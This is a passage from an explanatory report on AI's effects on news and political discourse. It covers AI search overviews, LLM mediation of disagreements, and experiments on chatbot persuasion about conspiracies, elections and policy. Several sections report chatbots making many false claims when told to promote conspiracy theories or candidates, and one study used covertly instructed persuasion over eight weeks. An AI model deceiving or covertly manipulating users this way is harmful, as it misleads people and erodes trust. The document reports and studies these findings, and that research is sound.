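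The losses vary so much partly because overviews appear mainly for questions. Suppose a site gets half its visits from Google, and an overview reduces clicks to it by 38%. If its readers arrive through typical trending searches, 13.7% of which show an overview, it loses 0.5 × 0.137 × 0.38 = 2.6% of its visits. If they arrive by asking questions, 64.7% of which show one, it loses 0.5 × 0.647 × 0.38 = 12.3%. Sites that explain things therefore stand to lose more visits than sites that break news, at least for now.

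At least half of the pages that overviews cite carry advertising, so publishers usually lose income when they lose a click. Google still sells advertisements on its results pages. During the study, publishers could keep their work out of overviews only with settings that also affected how they appeared in ordinary search results, so opting out could reduce their traffic even further. Xu and colleagues suggest licensing payments or a share of Google's revenue. Regulators in Britain and the European Union are examining the overviews.

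Chatbots may send readers to publishers more often than overviews do. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source, according to Press Gazette. But people tend to overstate such habits, and few people use chatbots for news so far. Chatbot users who clicked through were more likely than users of search or social media to say they wanted to verify the information.

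Xu and colleagues describe a possible loop in which publishers lose income and produce less, AI answers draw more on unvetted posts and become less accurate, and publishers have even less incentive to do original reporting. Nobody has measured the whole loop. But Suzgun and colleagues found that failed searches are already concentrated among questions about local events and little-known people, where a single article may be the only reliable account. If the newspaper that would have published that article closes, a chatbot will often still answer, using the most closely related page it can find.

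## AI as a go-between for people who disagree

Two people can accept the same facts and still despise each other or want opposite policies. Researchers have tried using LLMs as go-betweens in such disputes in three ways: rewording messages before people send them, drafting a statement that a divided group can accept, and talking with one person to make their opinion more moderate. The main experiments measured respect, agreement or moderation, but not whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

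### Rewording messages

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment from October 2022 that paired 1,574 Americans for online chats, matching people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who did not. In some conversations, chosen at random, one of the two people had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Whatever the tone, the assistant suggested three alternatives to that person's first message of more than four words, and did so again at every second turn afterwards. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's view without agreeing, and one was a more polite version of the message. Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives "I appreciate that you want to protect democracy" as an example of the second kind. The writer could send a suggestion, edit it or keep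 the original.

People accepted 1,798 of the assistant's 2,742 suggestions, about two-thirds. The partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people who chatted without the assistant. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents and hear them out, or about 6 points when the chat lasted long enough for four suggestions. Only 44% of participants were in chats of that length, so the larger figure is less certain. The people who used the assistant did not rate their conversations higher, but their respect for opponents rose by a similar amount.

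The assistant changed participants' views on gun laws no more than an ordinary chat did. Argyle and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests a tool can improve a conversation without manipulating opinions. They contacted participants again nearly three months later and found no sign that the benefits had lasted.

In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) used an LLM to vary political messages and asked people in the United States and Britain to reply. Messages with better reasons, a better tone and more willingness to compromise made a high-quality reply 1.6 to 2 times as likely. They also made people more open to other viewpoints, but didn't change their political attitudes.

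AI writing aids can backfire when they mainly help people write more. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI tools in discussion threads increased participation, but people had a lower opinion of the resulting comments, and the human conversation that followed also got worse.

The best-known use outside the laboratory is on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The site already showed a "Kindness Reminder" to people about to post a potentially hurtful comment. In 2023 it began to suggest kinder versions using OpenAI's technology, according to its launch announcement. Nextdoor (2024) reports that 26% of people who saw an AI rewording adopted it, far fewer than the two-thirds in the gun-control study, perhaps because people in the middle of a quarrel are less receptive than volunteers who have agreed to talk to an opponent.

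Nextdoor also reports that the reminders led to 15% less content that broke its rules, but this figure combines the AI version with the older one, so it doesn't show how much the AI added. In the Big Think interview *Social media supercharged our disagreements. Could AI help us resolve them?*, Christopher Bail, one of the gun-control researchers, describes a year-long Nextdoor trial of a version of the team's tool and reports a similar drop of about 15% in toxic language. Neither the company's announcement nor the interview gives the number of participants or a margin of error.

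Nextdoor has better published evidence on a different method, hiding offensive content. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomized trials there with 100,000 users each. The second cut views of offensive posts by 95%, but people did not visit more, write more or post offensive content less often. People usually don't know when their posts have been filtered, so they learn nothing from it. The paper also cites a large Twitter trial in which asking people to reconsider an offensive reply made them less likely to send it or to write offensive tweets later. This evidence suggests that rewording posts is more likely to change behaviour than hiding them.

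### The Habermas Machine

Helping a group agree on a text is a harder job, because the go-between has to deal with what people want as well as how they express it. The most thorough test comes from Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works with small groups, usually of five people who never talk to one another directly:

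1. Opinions. Each person privately writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. Candidate statements. An LLM drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. Predicted rankings. A second LLM, trained on earlier participants' choices, predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. Simulated vote. Software combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and picks the statements to show.
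5. Real vote. The members rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule selects a winner.
6. Critiques and revision. Each member privately writes what is wrong with the winner. The system drafts new versions, the members rank them, and they finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

In an invented example of how the voting rule can lead to a compromise, statement A is for a voting age of 16, statement B is for it in local elections only, and statement C is against it.

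| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

B wins because three of the five members prefer it to A and three prefer it to C, even though only one puts it first. The rule also prevents several near-identical statements from splitting the vote. When Tessler and colleagues tested the system with different parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements.

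The experiments involved 5,734 British residents. To compare the machine with people, the researchers added a sixth member to each of 75 groups to act as mediator, with brief training and the promise of a bonus for every winning statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Professional mediators might have done better than these amateurs.

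The critiques also helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68% of the time, depending on the group. A further test showed that they did not prefer it simply because they had put more work into it.

The researchers also asked people for their own position before and after. They measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one switch in every five discussions, or one participant in 25. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

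Agreement did not rise in 75 other groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. The mediation therefore seems to matter, but it may not require an AI. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence when the human mediator's statement had won. The machine is faster, taking seconds instead of minutes, and could in principle handle far more opinions than a person can read.

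The same team repeated the test with 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. This virtual citizens' assembly discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, and agreement rose by a similar amount to the earlier test. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. Four of the five clearest shifts were towards positions usually associated with the left. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements caused these shifts, but they had so few group discussions to compare that they could have missed a modest effect.

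Participants in these experiments each deliberated with at most a handful of others. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests how 1,000 people might do it. A hundred groups of ten would each agree on a statement, the machine would then look for common ground among ten groups at a time, and a last round would combine the ten results. People could inspect the text at every level. The researchers warn that a system built to please a very large group may produce short, bland statements, and that nobody can easily check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes invented ones.

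Even with a fast AI mediator, participants still have to read, write and return to the discussion. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but a person whose representative accepts a compromise may never have considered the other side's reasons.

Related tools have already had some practical use. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes a project built on vTaiwan, a scheme for public input into Taiwanese policy. Participants posted short statements and voted on one another's, and an LLM summarized the arguments to help produce a list of priorities for AI policy. Rappler, a Philippine news organization, had an LLM question people in focus groups and turn their answers into proposals, which the participants then voted on. These projects show that the method is workable, but they had no comparison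 groups, so they cannot show that it makes people less divided.

### Chatbots that argue for the middle

An AI go-between can also work with one person at a time. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested chatbots instructed to move people towards the midpoint of a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, in December 2024, 811 Americans talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes about US support for Ukraine. The midpoint represented keeping support at its current level, and Walter excluded people who already held that view.

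Most participants did not change their opinion. But those who talked to the moderating chatbot ended up 0.39 scale points closer to the midpoint, on average, than a control group. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15% in the chatbot group, from 1.86 to 1.58 points, and stayed the same in the control group. A month later Walter surveyed participants again, disguising the survey as an unrelated study. Seven in ten responded, and the chatbot's effect was still detectable.

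The control group also talked to a chatbot. Walter calls it neutral, but it was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in the opinion they already had. This may have stopped some people from reconsidering, which would make the moderating chatbot look more effective than it was.

The second experiment, run in August 2025, was about immigration and compared the chatbot with two alternatives. Some participants talked to a person who could earn $1 for moderating their view, and others read a plain list of the same arguments. Opinions moved towards the midpoint in all three groups, and the differences between the groups could have been due to chance. Participants enjoyed the chatbot most.

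Without an untreated group, even the shared movement toward the midpoint is hard to interpret. Walter had again excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, so careless or random changes in answers would bring some people to the middle, with nobody there at the start who could drift away. The first experiment had a control group to deal with this problem.

Neither experiment reduced affective polarization much. In the first, people said they understood their opponents better but did not like them more. In the second, the chatbot raised participants' belief that their opponents shared their moral values by only 2.9 points out of 100. When participants could give part of a dollar to someone with the opposite view, all three groups gave about the same, between 20 and 25 cents. Walter acknowledges that the conversations were short, took place in an online survey and used only one model.

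Debating with a chatbot has had similarly limited results. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), Americans argued about topics such as postal voting. Those who defended their own side to an AI became somewhat less hostile than people who did a similar task without AI, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Defending the other side with an AI brought no extra benefit.

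### What a shared statement can leave out

People who disagree may approve of a fluent AI-written paragraph because it avoids the point in dispute. A critique in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, points out that the Habermas Machine study never measured how participants felt about one another. They may have come to respect their opponents, or the machine's wording may have let them ignore the conflict.

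*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the online forum LessWrong, describes a session on compulsory voting. The machine produced a statement mainly against it, with a compromise that no participant had proposed, that the government should encourage people to vote without forcing them. Four of the five participants ended up opposing fines for non-voters, and one still disagreed. The final statement does not show how that person felt.

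The voting rule alone doesn't protect a minority. If three members in the invented example had put A first and B second, A would have beaten B by three votes to two, however much the other two hated A. The critiques seem to have helped minorities. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and the first statements gave their position a weight of 0.29, measured by where the statement fell between the two sides. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. A statement can still fall between two positions and leave out the minority's best argument.

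Philosophers have also questioned whether consensus should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out several opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of their disagreement. A system could also produce several statements. Lazar and Manuali describe a project by Fish and colleagues in which an LLM wrote a set of statements to represent different parts of a group. In a check afterwards, 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

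### Who sets the terms and who takes part

Whoever runs the mediator decides what people discuss and what counts as success. The DeepMind team screened its questions to avoid provoking offensive comments. Palomo Hernández, whose work is also summarized in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, argues that the system's goal, training data and method of combining opinions all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Walter's midpoint is an even clearer example. It was the support the US government was giving Ukraine at the time, so a change of policy would have changed which opinion the chatbot promoted as moderate.

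Human mediators make such choices too, often without stating them. The software's voting rule is at least explicit, so outsiders can examine and replace it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing participants the machine's predictions of their preferences so that they can correct mistakes. This would be a useful safeguard, because people considered the machine's statements less biased than human ones and so might check them less carefully.

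The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts. If five people share a false belief, it will write them a clear statement of that belief. Citizens' assemblies usually deal with this by hearing from experts first, but the virtual assembly had no such stage.

The people in these studies had all agreed to take part, and those who most need a mediator may refuse one. On Nextdoor, less than half a percent of users write almost 60% of the content that moderators remove. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) discusses research in which some groups became significantly less willing to accept mediation when told about AI's role. The assembly of 200 offers the best evidence so far against this concern, because its members resembled the population and the results held, but even they had volunteered for three hour-long sessions of political discussion. In the gun-control study, however, the assistant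 seemed to help most in the conversations that began with the greatest disagreement.

### Whether deliberation is the right model

Some political scientists reject the model of democracy behind these tools. They argue that people take part in politics mainly as members of parties, movements, churches and other lasting groups that compete for power. Groups that lose accept defeat because they expect another chance, and groups that must keep dealing with each other have a reason to honour their bargains. Five strangers who use one of these tools to agree on a paragraph have no such ties and no power to carry it out.

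The two camps draw opposite lessons from the rewriting of the US rules for allocating donated kidneys. Tessler, Evans and colleagues praise the public consultations that led to the new rules, regret that the process took 20 years, and hope that AI could make such consultations much faster. The critics think the long argument was valuable because it turned doctors, patients and donors' families with conflicting interests into a community that could live with a compromise. AI might have written the same rules far more quickly without persuading those groups to accept them.

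Research on conversations between people gives the critics some support. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022) found that a friendly conversation could make Americans warmer towards the other party's voters. It did not make them warmer towards that party's politicians or more committed to democratic accountability. The researchers tested only brief contact, so longer programmes might achieve more.

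The best reply is that lasting groups also have to agree on texts. A union could use an AI mediator to settle its own demands, and two parties could use one to draft a compromise that their leaders then bargain over and defend. Lazar and Manuali would similarly keep LLMs out of formal democratic decisions, because a fair and transparent procedure is part of what makes the result legitimate. They see more promise in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organize and hold their leaders to account.

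## Conversations that change minds, toward the truth or away from it

An AI mediator succeeds when a group agrees, whatever the group agrees on. In other research, a chatbot tries to persuade one person of a chosen conclusion, such as that a conspiracy theory is false, that a rumour about voting is unfounded or that one candidate deserves support. Chatbots can be persuasive in all three cases when people have agreed to talk to them, and about as persuasive when arguing for something untrue.

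### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that arguing with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the belief had not recovered two months later. They were testing the assumption, held by many psychologists, that evidence can do little against conspiracy theories because believers distrust official sources and can explain away whatever contradicts the theory. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. An LLM condensed this into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The chatbot then argued against the theory in three rounds, answering the participant's own reasons, while a control group chatted with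 it about something unrelated.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to look for the cause. The 1,290 Americans in their first experiment began with an average belief of about 82.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The chatbot aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
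| The chatbot's answers are about half as long | 13.8 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the chatbot will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The chatbot persuades without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly less effective. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so tone, length and openness about the goal may still matter a little.

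In a second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group. A single message that answered the person's own reasons, with no chance to reply, lowered belief by 11.8 points. The effect therefore seems to come mostly from relevant evidence rather than the back-and-forth. But most believers still believed after the standard conversation, with 23% of those who started above the midpoint of the scale ending below it.

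The evidence mostly contradicts another possible explanation, that participants deferred to the chatbot because they thought a machine would be neutral. Pooling three experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but that even people with fairly low trust moved by almost 11 points. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the method still worked when people thought they were talking to a human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded that chatbots succeed even though people know they are talking to an AI.

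If chatbot conversations change minds through evidence, they should work less well just after a shocking event, when little is known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this within days of two shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, the conversations lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and by 5.6 to 6.5 points compared with a plain list of the known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on the argument that it was too early to be sure.

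That tactic may explain why these chatbots did well while Grok did badly in the first days of the Israel-Iran war, since a chatbot can recommend patience without deciding whether a particular video is real. The later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump conversations, participants were less likely to believe in a cover-up of a second attempt on Trump's life. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later church shooting, though participants' general belief in conspiracy theories was about 3 points lower.

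### Warning voters before they meet a rumour

"Prebunking" means describing a false claim in a weakened form and explaining why it is wrong before people encounter it, so that they recognize it later. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, a study led from the California Institute of Technology, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested this on 5,432 registered US voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election.

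GPT-4o wrote the warnings, which covered claims either that non-citizens were voting in large numbers or that dead and impossibly old people were on the voter rolls. About one in ten participants received an article, and the rest talked to a chatbot that used the same material. A control group received AI-written material on neutral subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everybody then read two real articles that promoted the rumours and rated their agreement with the false claims from 0 to 10.

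Agreement rose by 0.19 points in the control group and fell by 0.13 in the group that had received a warning, a difference of 0.32. When the researchers contacted people again in the week after the election, the difference was 0.20. Belief in rumours on the other topic, which the warning had not mentioned, fell by more, 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. This may be because participants had not read articles promoting those rumours immediately beforehand, so the warning had less to counteract.

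The effects are small. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first difference would be about 3 points, less than half the effect of the conversations after the two shootings. The articles seemed to work about as well as the chatbot against rumours, but few people received an article, so the study could have missed a modest difference. If articles are as good, election officials could publish them without having to persuade anyone to talk to a chatbot.

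The warnings also raised confidence that the national vote would be counted accurately, by 0.16 points out of 10 overall and 0.25 among Republicans. After the election, this effect was too small to detect. Trump's win had changed Republicans' confidence by roughly a full point, several times the effect of the warnings. People's trust in an election evidently depends much more on who wins than on what they know about voter rolls.

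### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Fact-checks can't settle most political disputes, but facts still persuade people in them. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each model tried to persuade participants to adopt a given position in conversations that averaged nine minutes. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the average difference in opinion, in points on a 0 to 100 scale, between people who received the persuasive message and a control group.

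| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in a model's training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o of about the same size, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |
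| A conversation in place of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions by up to 27%. Personalization, which many people fear most, added less than a point with every method tried. With the software in the third row, a model small enough for a laptop became about as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. Anyone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the safeguards that large companies apply.

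The methods that worked best all produced more checkable claims. Each extra claim in a conversation went with a rise of about 0.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and made 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6. If the claims themselves do the persuading, they would account for most of the gap:

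(22.1 − 5.6) × 0.3 = 5 of the 6.5 extra points

Instructions to persuade through storytelling or appeals to people's moral values were less effective than the instruction to use facts.

The extra claims were also less reliable. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 78% to 62% when it was told to supply facts. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Model size was an exception, because among models with the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

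The falsehoods did not seem to add persuasive power, so they look like a side effect of producing so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Developers might therefore be able to train a model to be accurate without making it much less persuasive.

Newer models are more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI by 4.6 points more than that. The AI's lead over professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm was 5.9 points.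 In a further test, the AI raised more money for Save the Children than canvassers did, though neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

Speed and length explain much of the AI's advantage. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A debater in a live spoken argument would not face the same handicap, so the results apply only to text.

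Studies disagree on how much conversation itself adds. *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments in which tailored messages and long exchanges worked no better than one basic argument. In the conspiracy experiments, a single message also achieved most of the effect. Conversation may help mainly by letting the AI present more relevant facts, in which case a good enough article could do nearly as well.

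Much of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42% of it remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the humans' fell from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect in the 2024 conspiracy experiment held up better over two months. This may be because strong evidence about a factual question gives people something to remember, whereas their opinions on policy remain open to new arguments.

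### Chatbots that campaign for a candidate

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Voters talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for one of the leading candidates. According to Futurism, the chatbot for Kamala Harris persuaded one in 21 US participants (4.8%) to change their vote, and the one for Donald Trump persuaded one in 35 (2.9%). In Canada and Poland, the effect on voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate was larger, at about 10 points.

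The Spokesman-Review reports that the chatbots arguing for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. All of them had the same kind of task, so the imbalance probably comes from the models' training text or from post-training. The researchers used an AI tool to check the claims, and any bias in that tool could have widened the gap. True and false claims swayed voters about equally.

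This finding weakens the hope that arguments will win because they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same problem in the contest with human experts, where the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Few people would try to check 30 claims during a fast exchange, and those who tried could not do it.

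### Why the effects shrink outside a survey

Participants in these experiments are paid to discuss an assigned subject, and usually answer the final question a few minutes later. Voters can close the chat whenever they like. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, the political scientist Ethan Porter says it will be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots at all outside experiments.

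The best test so far of persuasion in everyday chatbot use took place in the months before the 2026 midterm elections. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and 3,160 voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

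The eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers measured the conversation's effect immediately, so some of it would have faded. But even if only a third of it lasted, it would be more than three times as large as the effect of the secret persuasion.

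Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, chose a topic connected to everyday worries about money, and later added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the argument. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's. A remark about basic income during a chat about rent is much less persuasive than a focused argument with plenty of facts.

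Velez and colleagues point out that arguing harder would make the attempt to persuade easier to notice. Users already rated their restrained chatbot as somewhat more biased and were less willing to recommend it. The experiment covers only one topic and one method of secret persuasion, so it does not show what a chatbot's owner could achieve by other means.

### The price of a changed vote

A campaign cares about what each additional vote costs. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated this after finding that chatbots persuaded people about as well as campaign videos when a survey required them to pay attention. In one experiment, both still had an effect of about 5 percentage points five weeks later. The cost then depends on how much a campaign must spend to reach a person and how likely that person is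 to change their mind:

cost per vote = cost of reaching one person ÷ chance of changing that person's vote

| Method | Cost per person | Assumed chance of a changed vote | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| Chatbot, with users recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, with users recruited through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |

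The assumptions strongly favour the chatbot. Chen and colleagues assumed that all of the chatbot's effect in a survey would carry over to real life, but only 1% of a video's, which was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked. With the experts' median answer of 14%, the video would have a 0.7% chance of changing a vote and would cost $0.05 ÷ 0.007, or about $7 per vote, much less than the chatbot. The estimates of $48 to $74 per vote for the chatbot and $100 for the video are therefore weak evidence that chatbots save campaigns money.

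Chatbots are also harder to use on a large scale. When the researchers ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to chat, 8,253 people saw it and 73 of them, less than 1%, sent at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

### How much an election could move

A short calculation shows how reach and fading limit the effect. Suppose that a campaign gets 10% of voters to have a persuasive conversation. Each conversation wins 4 points, which is close to the average of the Harris and Trump results, and a third of the effect lasts until election day. Across all voters, the average effect is:

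0.10 × 4 × 1/3 = 0.13 points

If these votes switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by twice as much, about 0.27 points. That would decide only a very close race, such as the 2000 presidential vote in Florida, where the official margin was 537 votes. Conversations in the last days of a campaign would matter more because little of the effect would have time to fade. With no fading, the average effect would be 0.4 points. A campaign could also concentrate on a few closely divided districts. But if both sides used equally good chatbots, much of the effect would cancel out.

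During the 2026 midterms, a growing number of campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, did so despite being, in Parsi's own words, "personally pretty against AI". These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds.

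WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* gives figures from Vector Political, which sells such a service. About 5 to 10% of people reply to its texts, and 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages, so about 0.5 to 2% of recipients have a long conversation. If 1% of all voters had one, the average effect in the calculation would fall to about 0.013 points. The firm has an interest in reporting high numbers, and its figures measure conversations, not changed votes.

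Voters can also start the conversation themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some people used AI to research their ballots and even to choose candidates. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) found that chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates. When someone asks a chatbot for advice, a campaign doesn't have to spend money to get their attention.

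Such requests seem to be a tiny part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in late September 2026, when about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Chatbots have so many users that even small shares can add up to many people. But most of those people will get an ordinary answer from a chatbot that hasn't been told to persuade them.

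### Telling correction from manipulation

The conspiracy experiments raised hopes because the chatbot was arguing for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether arguing for the truth had made the chatbot more persuasive. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against it. An ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. The one-point difference between these effects could be due to chance. People assigned to the chatbot promoting the theory reported getting more new information and better arguments than those assigned to the one arguing against it.

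The researchers repeated the test with four newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they told the models to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
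| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. Developers can therefore make a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but most had not at the time of the test.

People were more careful in public than in private. After a chatbot argued against a theory, the share of participants willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance. The posts were an exercise, but the result suggests that people may spread false beliefs they got from a chatbot less readily than corrections.

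If correction and manipulation use the same technique and have effects of the same size, accuracy is part of what separates them. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to refute them hardly changed. In some conversations the model began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote.

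But true statements can also mislead. Without the instruction to be truthful, the most accurate quarter of GPT-4o's conversations in favour of a theory still raised belief by 11.5 points. The model picked suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them. A fact-checker who went through such a conversation claim by claim might find nothing to correct, so the overall picture has to be fair as well as each statement.

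The chatbot in *Just the Facts* lost little or none of its effect when people knew that it was meant to change their minds, so an honest corrector doesn't need to hide its purpose. When another chatbot pointed out the false claims in conversations that had moved people toward a conspiracy theory, those people came to believe the theory less than they had at the start. A similar review of the corrective conversations left their effect in place.

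These results suggest testing persuasion by asking whether the new opinion would survive if the person learned what the persuader wanted and heard the other side's best reply. A chatbot that openly campaigns for a candidate with accurate and fairly chosen facts passes this test, whichever candidate it supports, but one that refutes a false theory with invented evidence fails, even though its conclusion is true. In the experiments, the researchers supplied the reply within minutes, but someone talking to a chatbot at home has to look for it.

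## Fake accounts and fabricated evidence

Most people in the persuasion experiments knew they were talking to a chatbot, whereas a covert influence operation depends on people not knowing. Its operator runs accounts that appear to belong to ordinary people. Readers who see many of these accounts agree may wrongly conclude that an opinion is widespread, even if no single post changes their minds.

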